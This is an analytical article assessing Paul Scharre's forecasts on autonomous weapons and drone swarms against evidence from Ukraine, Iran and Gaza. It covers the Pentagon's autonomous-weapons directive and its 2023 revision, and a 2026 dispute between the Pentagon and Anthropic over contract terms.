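# Paul Scharre's forecasts on autonomous weapons and military AI, and how they have held up

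## Scharre's career and the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst who writes about autonomous weapons and the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked at the Pentagon, where he led the working group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons. The policy took effect in November 2012. In 2013 he left for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on military affairs, and he is now its executive vice president. He told TIME that his interest in robots began in 2007, when his unit came across a roadside bomb in Iraq. He expected a technician in a heavy suit to defuse it, but a small robot came instead.

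Most of Scharre's forecasts are in three works. *The Coming Swarm* (2014), a CNAS report, covers cheap robots that fight in large coordinated groups. *Army of None* (2018) covers weapons that choose their own targets, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) covers the AI competition between the United States and China. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran and the growth of the AI industry have since provided plenty of evidence for checking these forecasts. The 2012 directive came before all three works. People often get its details wrong, which matters because Scharre still uses its vocabulary.

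### Who picks the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether a person or the machine picks the target, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* cites the Israeli-made Harop, a flying munition that searches an area for radar emissions, chooses an emitter and attacks it.

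A human-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with a person watching who can stop it, often called a human "on the loop". The Aegis air defense system on US Navy ships can work this way. When missiles are coming in too fast for people to respond, the crew can switch on an automatic mode that detects and shoots down the threats by itself. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that militaries have had such defenses since at least the 1980s, though they have rarely used the automatic modes in war.

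A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, which puts the human "in the loop". The weapon can still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and steer through the last stretch of flight by itself. The standard example is a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to an aircraft that the pilot selected.

Missiles that find their target only after launch are a borderline case, because the operator never sees them lock on. The Pentagon counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. By the same logic, the same missile is an autonomous weapon if the crew fires it at a patch of sea in the hope that a ship is there.

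### What the directive requires

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines terms such as "autonomous weapon system", "operator" and "regression testing", but not "appropriate".

The directive also requires developers to test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time the commander intended, it must break off or ask a human for more input. It must also resist hijacking, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off.

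The drafters then sorted weapons into those that can go through the ordinary purchasing process and those that need extra approval from the top. In the 2012 text, three groups escaped the extra approval:

- Semi-autonomous weapons. If one is on an unmanned vehicle and loses its communications link, it must not start choosing targets for itself.
- Human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so long as they do not select humans as targets.
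- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

Anything else needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and again before the weapon reaches troops. In 2012 these officials were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the first review, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment and limits the harm from failures, that realistic test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second, they check again using actual test results, operator training and a full legal review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

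Some things fall outside the directive altogether, including cyberweapons, mines, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### Not a ban, and not a human in the loop

None of these rules prohibits an autonomous weapon. A drone that finds and attacks people without supervision would have to pass the senior review, but the directive allows the reviewers to approve it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the later revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

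US policy does not require a human to approve each attack, although the belief that it does is at least as common as the opposite misreading. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior officers strongly believe humans should stay in the loop, but "that's not actually official US policy". The policy requires human judgment over the use of force in general, which a commander can exercise by deciding where, when and against what to switch a weapon on.

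Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and objected that neither the 2012 version nor its successor defines "appropriate". The US government had already said in an August 2018 white paper that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, settings, and even functions of a single weapon.

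That is a decent reason not to write one rule for every weapon, since a ship's missile defense and a drone that targets infantry shouldn't have to meet the same standard. But the critics' practical complaint still holds, because nobody outside the Pentagon can look at a weapon and tell whether it passes.

Human Rights Watch also noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Either the Pentagon had built nothing that needed it, or the process was missing weapons that should have been reviewed. Scharre's own account gives some support to the second explanation.

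### The 2023 revision

A May 2017 amendment to the Department of Defense (2012) directive only updated office titles and references. The substantive revision was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) went through the new directive line by line and acknowledged flaws in the 2012 version, which he had worked on. He wrote that the old directive didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. The purchasing process had no box to check, so a weapon that needed review could be missed.

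The revision fixed that by creating a working group to advise weapon developers, naming the office that receives requests, adding a flowchart, and requiring officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt. Breaking Defense (2023) described the new version, which is 24 pages long compared with the original 15, as a clear procedure with no major new limits.

The revised directive kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the core definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre considered its most significant clarification to be the new definition of "specific target group", a phrase the 2012 directive had used without explanation in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The phrase now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a model of tank.

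This matters for a weapon such as a drone that can recognize tanks. If a soldier marks one tank on a screen and the drone steers itself in, or marks a particular column and the drone picks a tank within it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. But if the soldier sends the drone to a district to hit any tank of a certain model, the drone is selecting the target, and three senior officials have to approve the weapon twice. Under the 2012 wording, a program manager could have argued that "tanks of that model" were a specific target group and skipped the review.

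Other changes make the rules stricter in some ways and looser in others. Weapons must now stay within geographic limits as well as time limits, and a substantial change to an approved weapon's software or mission requires a new review. Any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review unless another exemption covers it. However, the semi-autonomous exemption no longer includes the old rule about lost communications links.

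Some changes loosened the rules. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works, rather than "ensure" it. A supervised defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people supervising it, and it may defend uncrewed vehicles without special approval. Any one of the three reviewing officials can now request the urgent-need waiver, which previously required all three. The waiver clause also no longer excludes the legal review from what can be waived, though another section still requires one.

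Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive and of any waiver, and to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In early 2026 this fairly obscure policy became the subject of a public fight. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

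The refusal mattered because Claude was the first commercial language model with clearance for classified networks. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that Anthropic had also questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the administration canceled the company's federal contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in two lawsuits.

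Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which banned using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* argues that this promise is rather weak because there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

US policy under the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each attack. With its clause on weapons, Anthropic was therefore asking for a limit that the government had declined to set for itself.

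In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (March 2026), Scharre spent little time on who was right and argued that the larger problem is how humans keep control of a war that machines fight at machine speed. He wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to have rules for it, for the practical reason that militaries need their weapons to work as intended.

His example was the Army's Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Humans were in the loop both times, but automation had helped keep them from understanding what the system was doing. After the second incident, commanders effectively took Patriot out of action for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. The example is a good one because it counts against the view that having a human press the button is enough to ensure human control.

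He also called it a fallacy that policies and ethical worries are holding back military AI, and instead blamed bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture. He led the drafting of the main policy, so he is not a neutral witness. The record partly supports him, because no weapon was known to have entered the policy's review by 2019, so the review can't have blocked many. But his own notes on the 2023 revision describe a process that people inside the Pentagon struggled to use, and a confusing rule can put people off without formally stopping them.

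The administration believed there were too many restraints. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, and to make sure no supplier can switch off or restrict an AI system the military depends on.

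Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organization to use these weapons in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported plans for a new four-star command for drones and robots, due to start work by October 1, 2027.

### Do the definitions still work?

The order to rewrite the directive started a debate over whether its categories still fit. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wanted to update the definitions but keep the basic approach. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for a much wider definition covering the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

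The case for a wider scope is strongest for software that doesn't fire weapons. A language model that helps staff officers plan strikes is a decision-support system, which makes recommendations while a human gives the order. The 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapons, so on a plain reading it doesn't cover such a model. Yet Horowitz now sees much of the danger in these systems. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he worries less about killer drones than about generals trusting such software too much.

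The 2023 glossary slightly changed the definition of "target selection". In 2012, it was the determination that a target is to be engaged; now it is the identification of a target for engagement. If software identifies a hundred targets and a tired officer approves them all in ten minutes, the officer has clearly done the "determination", but it is harder to say who did the "identification". The directive still classes the weapon that strikes them as semi-autonomous so long as the operator keeps control over the decision. It sets no minimum for how much thought the operator must give that decision.

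The definitions work reasonably well for a missile or a drone, where someone can identify when the target is selected. They are much less useful for planning software, and a rewrite that only tidied the existing categories would not fix that.

### How to score a forecast

Checking Scharre's forecasts means working out what he said would happen and by when, not just asking whether the world now looks roughly as he described. His dates are often loose. He told 80,000 Hours that a shift to swarm warfare would probably come "over the next several decades". That forecast cannot have failed by December 2026, so the best rating it can get for now is "undecided", with a note on which way things are moving.

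The next question is whether what Scharre forecast happened in the sense he meant. The definitions matter because a drone that steers itself to a target a soldier chose is not evidence for a forecast about weapons that choose their own targets.

The last question is whether the forecast came true for the reason Scharre gave. If an analyst expects a currency to fall because of a bad harvest, and it falls because of a bank run, the analyst has predicted the direction correctly but learned nothing that will help with the next forecast. Scharre's readers include people who write military policy, and they need his reasons to be right as well as the outcomes he predicts.

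## Cheap drones and robot swarms: the 2014 forecast and the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Scharre's swarm forecast began as a criticism of the high price of US ships and aircraft. In *The Coming Swarm* and related articles, published in 2014 and 2015, he argued that the military kept buying better ships and aircraft but ending up with fewer of them. In The National Interest's *America's Secret Weapon for Battlefield Dominance*, he pointed out that between 2001 and 2008 the base budgets of the Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 percent after inflation, while the number of combat ships fell by 10 percent and the number of combat aircraft by nearly 20 percent.

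He illustrated the danger with a 2008 RAND Corporation study of an air war over Taiwan. RAND's analysts assumed that every missile from an American F-22 fighter hit and every Chinese missile missed. The United States still lost, because the F-22s ran out of missiles and the remaining Chinese fighters attacked the tankers and command aircraft.

### A deluge is not a swarm

His remedy was to restore mass, the military strength that comes from numbers, by buying many cheap uncrewed vehicles. In *Swarming the Battlefield* (Defense News, 2015), he argued that such a force weakens gradually as the enemy shoots machines down, whereas losing one expensive ship removes a lot of strength at once. The enemy also has to find and hit many more targets.

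Scharre expected cooperation between robots to add coordination, intelligence and speed. In *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), he defined a swarm as separate elements that coordinate and adapt their movements to form a coherent whole. Its members could attack from several directions at once, repair a communications network when some of them are lost, or identify an object by voting. He wrote that "a deluge is not a swarm" because even ten thousand drones can do none of this if they don't coordinate.

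The distinction splits the forecast into two parts that can come true separately. The deluge has arrived, and swarms have barely started.

### The drones arrived in Ukraine first

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026), Scharre wrote that Ukraine makes about four million drones a year and that drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Casualties and missions are different measures, but both are strong evidence that large numbers of cheap drones matter.

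The evidence at sea is a bit less clear. Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years and damaged dozens more, and Scharre contrasts a $300,000 drone boat with a warship worth hundreds of millions. But he credits drone boats and anti-ship missiles together, so the 13 sinkings can't be credited to drones alone. War on the Rocks' *The Calm Before the Swarm* (2024) argued that long-range anti-ship missiles remain the dominant weapon at sea and that robots had not yet changed the paradigm. Missiles are also much cheaper than ships, so this objection weakens the case for robots more than the case for cheap weapons.

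Scharre also got the reason right. He expected the technology to come from the commercial sector and spread to everyone, and small military drones do rely on parts and designs from the hobby market. But he was writing for a rich military whose weapons had become too expensive to buy in large numbers, and he didn't anticipate that a much poorer country fighting for survival would be the one to take up the idea.

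### Nowhere to gather an army

In his Senate testimony, *Future of Warfare* (November 2015), Scharre described a contest between hiding and finding. He thought growing computing power would help the finder, because software can combine data from several sensors and pick a faint target out of the noise. He advised the military to spread out its forces and use decoys.

That mechanism is now visible along the whole front in Ukraine, where drones watch constantly, so neither side can gather troops for an assault unnoticed. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2026) compares the result to World War I, with trenches and a wide no man's land where soldiers die quickly. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that drones seem to be making the front more static, but that there are many other causes.

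In 2015 Scharre borrowed a history of warfare from the analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, in which armies progress from melee to mass to maneuver and finally to swarming. Cheap drones were supposed to help carry war past maneuver, but in Ukraine they have helped to stop it. These drones don't swarm, so the theory hasn't been tested yet, but nothing in it suggested that trench warfare like that of 1916 would return before swarming.

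### How much real coordination is there?

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, counts drones as one swarm if they have the same objective and autonomously share information that affects what they do. The number of drones doesn't matter, so a group of three can qualify even if a group of three hundred doesn't.

The best combat evidence for swarming comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a night attack in which three drones set the timing of their own strike on a Russian position, after an operator had marked out a search area and ordered them to attack once they located the target. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* explains that a reconnaissance drone maps the route and the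 bombers work out their order of attack. Analysts called this the first known routine use of swarming in combat, but it was small in scale, and early missions overloaded the drones' network.

Kryzhanivska (2025), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reported groups of three to eight drones in combat, with groups of 25 in development and hopes of reaching 100. Swarmer told Defense One (2025) that soldiers had used its software in more than 70,000 operations, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor later put the figure above 100,000. But these counts may include missions that didn't involve a swarm, and Swarmer has an incentive to impress investors. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), the company's chief executive said one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that actual numbers were lower so far.

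A year later, there is still no sign of large swarms at the front. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* concluded in 2026 that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine, and described the current technology as one operator running several machines. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) gives an example from November. A soldier marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that don't collide, and cargo drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The soldier then switches from drone to drone, flying each one by hand for the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month this way. The ministry does not describe the drones adapting to one another.

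Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, disagree with RUSI and argue that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and NATO must catch up. Much of this dispute is about what "swarm" means. They are right if the term includes software that lets one person run several drones, but RUSI is right under Scharre's definition.

Russia's mass drone attacks on Ukrainian cities aren't swarms either. They are deluges, which have numbers but no coordination, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of "swarm" to describe them. Russia launched about 5,300 drones of the Shahed type, a cheap Iranian design that flies into its target, in October 2025 alone, according to CSIS. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones because the Russians lack the software to plan them properly. If so, Scharre was right that numbers without coordination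 waste a lot of effort.

### From "they're here" to "several decades" to "soon"

Scharre has considerably changed his estimate of when robot swarms will arrive. In January 2015 he wrote in Defense News that "robot swarms are real, they're here", based on a Navy demonstration in which one sailor directed several small boats. In October 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the shift to swarm warfare would take several decades, and that small swarms for tactical jobs, such as reconnaissance or striking targets that humans had approved, might come in 15 to 20 years.

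That second estimate is odd, because the report of Swarmer's three-drone attack had come out the month before. He may have meant routine use across armies rather than first use in combat. Even so, the 2040s looks too late for small tactical swarms, since a startup was already selling them in 2025.

The June 2026 essay predicted that drones would "soon" coordinate more closely and that tomorrow's swarms would contain thousands of them. One can reconcile these forecasts by saying that the first steps are close and the full transformation is far off, but that gives very little help to someone deciding what to buy in 2028.

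### One pilot per drone

In 2015 Scharre wrote that remotely piloting each robot would take too many people once militaries had large numbers of them. *Commanding the Swarm*, from the same War on the Rocks series, predicted more bluntly that although most vehicles at the time had a remote pilot or driver, future ones would not.

Ukraine used a pilot for each drone anyway. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 drones in the air need 10,000 people to fly them. The total number of people needed is higher, since CSIS counts three to six for a single strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. Besides the pilot, the team can include a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. As of June 2026, according to Scharre, most drones still had a remote pilot or only simple automation.

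So the claim was wrong as he stated it. The demand for personnel turned out to be high but manageable, at least for a country at war. Staffing is still a problem, though. Swarmer's chief executive told Euromaidan Press that the shortage of qualified pilots is the key problem at the front, and the company told Defense One that its software cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three. Scharre was right that the demand for personnel would push militaries toward autonomy, but he expected it to become unmanageable too soon.

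### What it costs to shoot back

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attack cost. In *Counter-Swarm* (2015), Scharre warned that shooting down a thousand-dollar drone with a million-dollar missile was not cost-effective. Eleven years later, Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles in a 39-day war, and the United States and its partners had to defend against them with the weapons they already had.

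His essay in Foreign Affairs gives prices for three American interceptors, and puts the Shahed at $35,000 or, on some recent estimates, only $7,000. Dividing one by the other gives these ratios, where anything above 1 favors the attacker:

| Interceptor | Price | Against a $35,000 Shahed | Against a $7,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
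| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

A defender who shoots down a Shahed with a Patriot spends far more than the attacker, whether the Shahed costs $7,000 or $35,000. With a Merops, the defender spends less than the attacker at the higher estimate but more at the lower one. Whether cheap interceptors have solved the problem therefore depends on the Shahed's actual cost, which nobody outside Iran and Russia seems to know very well.

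The table also assumes that every shot hits. Scharre told the Senate in 2015 that stopping a missile takes several interceptors. If the same is true of drones, the cost ratios get worse for the defender. Firing two Patriots at each Shahed raises the ratio to 229 to 1, and firing three Merops raises even the favorable case to about 1.3 to 1.

Comparing the prices of the missile and the drone also leaves out the value of the drone's target. This is a bigger omission, and it makes the defender's position look worse than it is. Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million, as much as 75 Patriot missiles. If a $4 million Patriot saves an aircraft like that from a $7,000 drone, the defender comes out far ahead, even though the missile costs 571 times as much as the drone. Scharre's claim that shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot "will only ever be a Pyrrhic victory" is therefore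 too strong.

Running out of missiles is a more serious problem than the bad cost ratio, which a rich country can tolerate for a long time. By his figures, the United States used about half its Patriot missiles in the war, and replacing them will take years.

In 2015 Scharre hoped that new kinds of guns would fix the ratio, but this forecast was clearly wrong. He told the Senate that railguns, which launch a projectile with electromagnetic force instead of an explosive, showed the most promise against ballistic missiles, though he noted how much power they need. He had also written in *Counter-Swarm* that the Navy would test one at sea in 2016. By 2018 the Pentagon seemed to prefer a very fast shell that ordinary guns can fire (Shmuel 2018, *The Coming Swarm Might Be Dead on Arrival*). The Navy suspended the railgun program in 2021. Against Iran, the United States still relied on missiles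 and used up 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which are built to stop ballistic missiles.

### The plan to keep America ahead

Scharre wanted the United States to build robot swarms, and in January 2015 he called them "key to sustaining US military dominance". So far they have not sustained it. Replicator, a Pentagon program launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, produced only hundreds. Ukraine's four million drones a year are 80 times the 50,000 that the US Army is acquiring. This compares a whole country with one military service, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of that size.

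In 2014 Scharre gave a decent explanation for the excessive cost of American weapons. He argued in The National Interest that they cost too much because they take 20 to 30 years to develop, and officials keep adding requirements during that time. He noted that carmakers take only a few years to build products with more lines of code than a fighter jet. In 2026 he gave nearly the same diagnosis, saying that the country isn't good at building things cheaply or quickly.

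In his 2015 articles, Scharre described commercial innovations as widely available to friend and foe alike. That description fits the market for small drones less well, because a Chinese company, DJI, dominates it. The Pentagon doesn't want to depend on China, so it pays far more for American models.

Scharre also warned in 2015 that other countries and armed groups might adopt swarms more eagerly than the US military, which had invested heavily in older weapons. The warning deserves some credit, though a sympathetic reader could use it to call him right whatever happened. His hope for a US lead was more central, because the articles as a whole assumed that the United States could get ahead if it tried. By June 2026 he had changed his mind, writing that the United States has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies, including AI, and will not be able to gain one.

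The Pentagon is now trying much harder to acquire drones in large numbers. It has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, or around $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. The group that replaced Replicator started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts its 2027 budget request at roughly $54 billion. If manufacturers meet these targets, the gap in drone numbers will be much smaller in two years.

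### Guns, evolution and Slaughterbots

In September 2018 Shmuel, an Israeli military analyst, made the sharpest attack on the forecast, arguing that cheap guns would beat cheap drones. Shmuel reasoned that no machine can be cheap, fast, agile and long-ranged at once, so a very large swarm must be made up of slow, fragile ones, a problem militaries solved in World War II with anti-aircraft artillery. Shmuel assumed that a $3,000 shell would destroy any drone within 50 meters of the burst, and noted that military drones then cost at least $28,000.

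That price floor has since collapsed, judging by the Pentagon's $3,000 drones and the $7,000 estimate for the Shahed. Guns also reach only a few kilometers, so covering a long front or a whole country takes a great many. Artillery did not stop drones from becoming the main killer in Ukraine. Shmuel's argument does hold up on the economics, since he expected defenders to find something cheap eventually. The Merops is an example, although it is a small drone, and Scharre had proposed fighting drones with cheaper drones in 2015.

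Other critics accept that drones matter but doubt that they change the nature of war. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, said in CFR's *Are We Ready?* that things are "increasingly different" but that he doesn't love the word "revolutionary". *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) goes further, arguing that when evenly matched countries fight for survival, the war escalates until only large numbers of people can settle it. Ukraine's trenches are good evidence for that. Scharre mostly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect bloodless battles between robots, and compared the idea to the Gatling gun inventor's hope that automatic fire would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield.

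Other critics thought Scharre was too relaxed. The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* shows swarms of tiny drones hunting down and killing people. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who helped write it, and his colleagues argued in IEEE Spectrum that such weapons could kill on a massive scale. Scharre argued that the film was misleading. In his last reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he cited an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted that armed groups would launch more and larger attacks of this kind, using increasingly autonomous drones and eventually swarms, but thought it unlikely that these attacks could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

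The Houthis' drone and missile attacks on Red Sea shipping from late 2023 fit the first half of that prediction. The second half depends on whether the main constraint is pilots or hardware. Scharre has conceded much of Russell's point about pilots, since he now says that autonomy would let one person launch a hundred drones and that software costs almost nothing to copy. But someone still has to build the drones and move them into place, and Ukraine needed a national war effort to field millions of them. This need for hardware favors Scharre's view where armed groups are concerned, but it is much less reassuring about governments, which can build factories.

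### The war he expected Russia to win

Scharre's biggest misjudgment about Ukraine was expecting a quick Russian victory, an error that had little to do with drones. He told 80,000 Hours that he, like many military analysts, thought Russia would win within 30 days of invading in 2022, as it should have on paper. He attributes the error to things that are hard to count, such as morale, leadership and corruption in the ranks.

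That should make readers a little wary of the rest of his method. It relies on things an analyst can count, such as shrinking fleets, missiles per fighter and dollars per interceptor, and in 2022 counts like these pointed to the wrong winner. The introduction to a July podcast, Foreign Affairs' *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026), says the outcomes in Iran and Ukraine may seem surprising but that Scharre argues they should not be, although at least one of them surprised him.

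## Weapons that choose their own targets: "Army of None" and the evidence from Ukraine and Gaza

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre asked what would happen once a military drone had as much autonomy as a self-driving car and could find and attack the enemy without human permission. "We're not there yet," he said in a Carnegie Council talk that year, also titled *Army of None*, but he expected the technology to take militaries there, though he didn't say when.

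A few autonomous weapons existed long before the book. Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts radars as the Harop does, can search an area hundreds of kilometers across for up to two and a half hours. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship missile that flew over the horizon and looked for Soviet ships, but withdrew it in the 1990s. People in the Navy told Scharre they had struggled to decide when to use it. The missile was expensive and wouldn't come back, so there was little reason to launch one without knowing where the enemy was. Scharre thought drones would change this, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home.

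His forecast was therefore that militaries would start using such weapons widely, and that this would be dangerous.

### From a jammed radio to a flash war

The argument starts with jamming, which an enemy can use to cut the radio link between a remotely piloted drone and its pilot. Designers have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link will fly home, hit a target programmed before takeoff, or attack a new target it finds. Many of the most valuable targets, such as North Korea's mobile missile launchers, move around, so a drone limited to preplanned targets will miss them.

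Speed is another reason to leave humans out of the decision. In the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017), Scharre counted more than 30 nations with supervised autonomous defenses for ships, bases and vehicles. He expected the pressure for speed to spread, and told 80,000 Hours that a military might have to keep up with an enemy whose machines make faster but worse decisions.

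The software is also brittle, meaning that it can work well in the conditions its developers tested and fail badly outside them. In war, the enemy is trying to create conditions the developers didn't test. And no one can test how two hostile militaries' systems will behave together, because neither side will show the other its code. Scharre fears that the machines will react to each other and escalate the fighting before people can intervene, which he calls a flash war. He connects it to the "battlefield singularity", some Chinese scholars' term for the point where combat becomes too fast for human control. In 2025 he thought that point might be several decades away.

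### Patriot missiles and the stock market

Scharre's main evidence for brittleness is the pair of Patriot shootdowns in 2003, which killed three airmen. In one case, the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for its radar, and the crew had only seconds to decide whether to believe it. In the other, the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Nobody meant to fire, but when a commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, the system was in automatic mode and launched a missile that hit a US Navy fighter.

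The flash war idea comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. The Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. US regulators found that a large automated sell order set off the crash, and that high-speed trading programs then rapidly passed contracts back and forth to one another. Prices in the futures market began to recover after the exchange's safety system paused trading for five seconds.

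Scharre's remedy is a human "circuit breaker", a person who supervises the machines and can stop them. The analogy is weaker here because an exchange can pause trading for everyone, while a commander can pause only one side's weapons. Exchanges also canceled thousands of the worst trades that day, but a missile strike can't be undone. Scharre concedes much of this, telling 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in war. A human circuit breaker could still help in a crisis that both sides want to end. But once the shooting has started, a race for speed would push militaries to remove it.

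### Jamming in Ukraine

The prediction about jamming has held up well. Ukraine and Russia both responded to jamming with terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone on its final approach even if the link fails. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reported in October that the use of AI-guided drones is growing and that jamming may lose its effectiveness as a result.

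Jamming makes autonomy more useful, but both armies also get around it with drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect.

Software that can follow a truck a pilot picked already has much of what it needs to find one by itself. In CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), Scharre called the step from terminal guidance to full target selection small technically but consequential morally and legally. He cited the Ukrainian company Saker, which claimed in 2023 that its drone had already carried out autonomous attacks, though nobody had independently verified this. A UN panel had earlier described Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link, but its report doesn't make clear whether they killed anyone, as Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted.

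### The test near Bakhmut

A more specific claim emerged in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input.

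Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that human-piloted drones flew over after the attack, and the Ukrainians concluded that it had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The figure of at least two dead is based on that assessment, because nobody watched the deaths through the attacking drones' cameras.

If the account is true, these were autonomous weapons by any definition, since humans chose only the area. But it comes from one person who makes drones for a living, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine officially says it doesn't field such systems, which is a little hard to reconcile with former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov's statement in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing in Crimea AI that selects targets independently.

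### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a small winged drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian investigators and drone experts believe that Russian operators sent the drone to the gas station and left it to pick out a propane tank there.

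The investigators' evidence is that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that about six flew together without any of them transmitting a radio signal. The investigators also found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones, containing unencrypted images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the software could recognize and attack.

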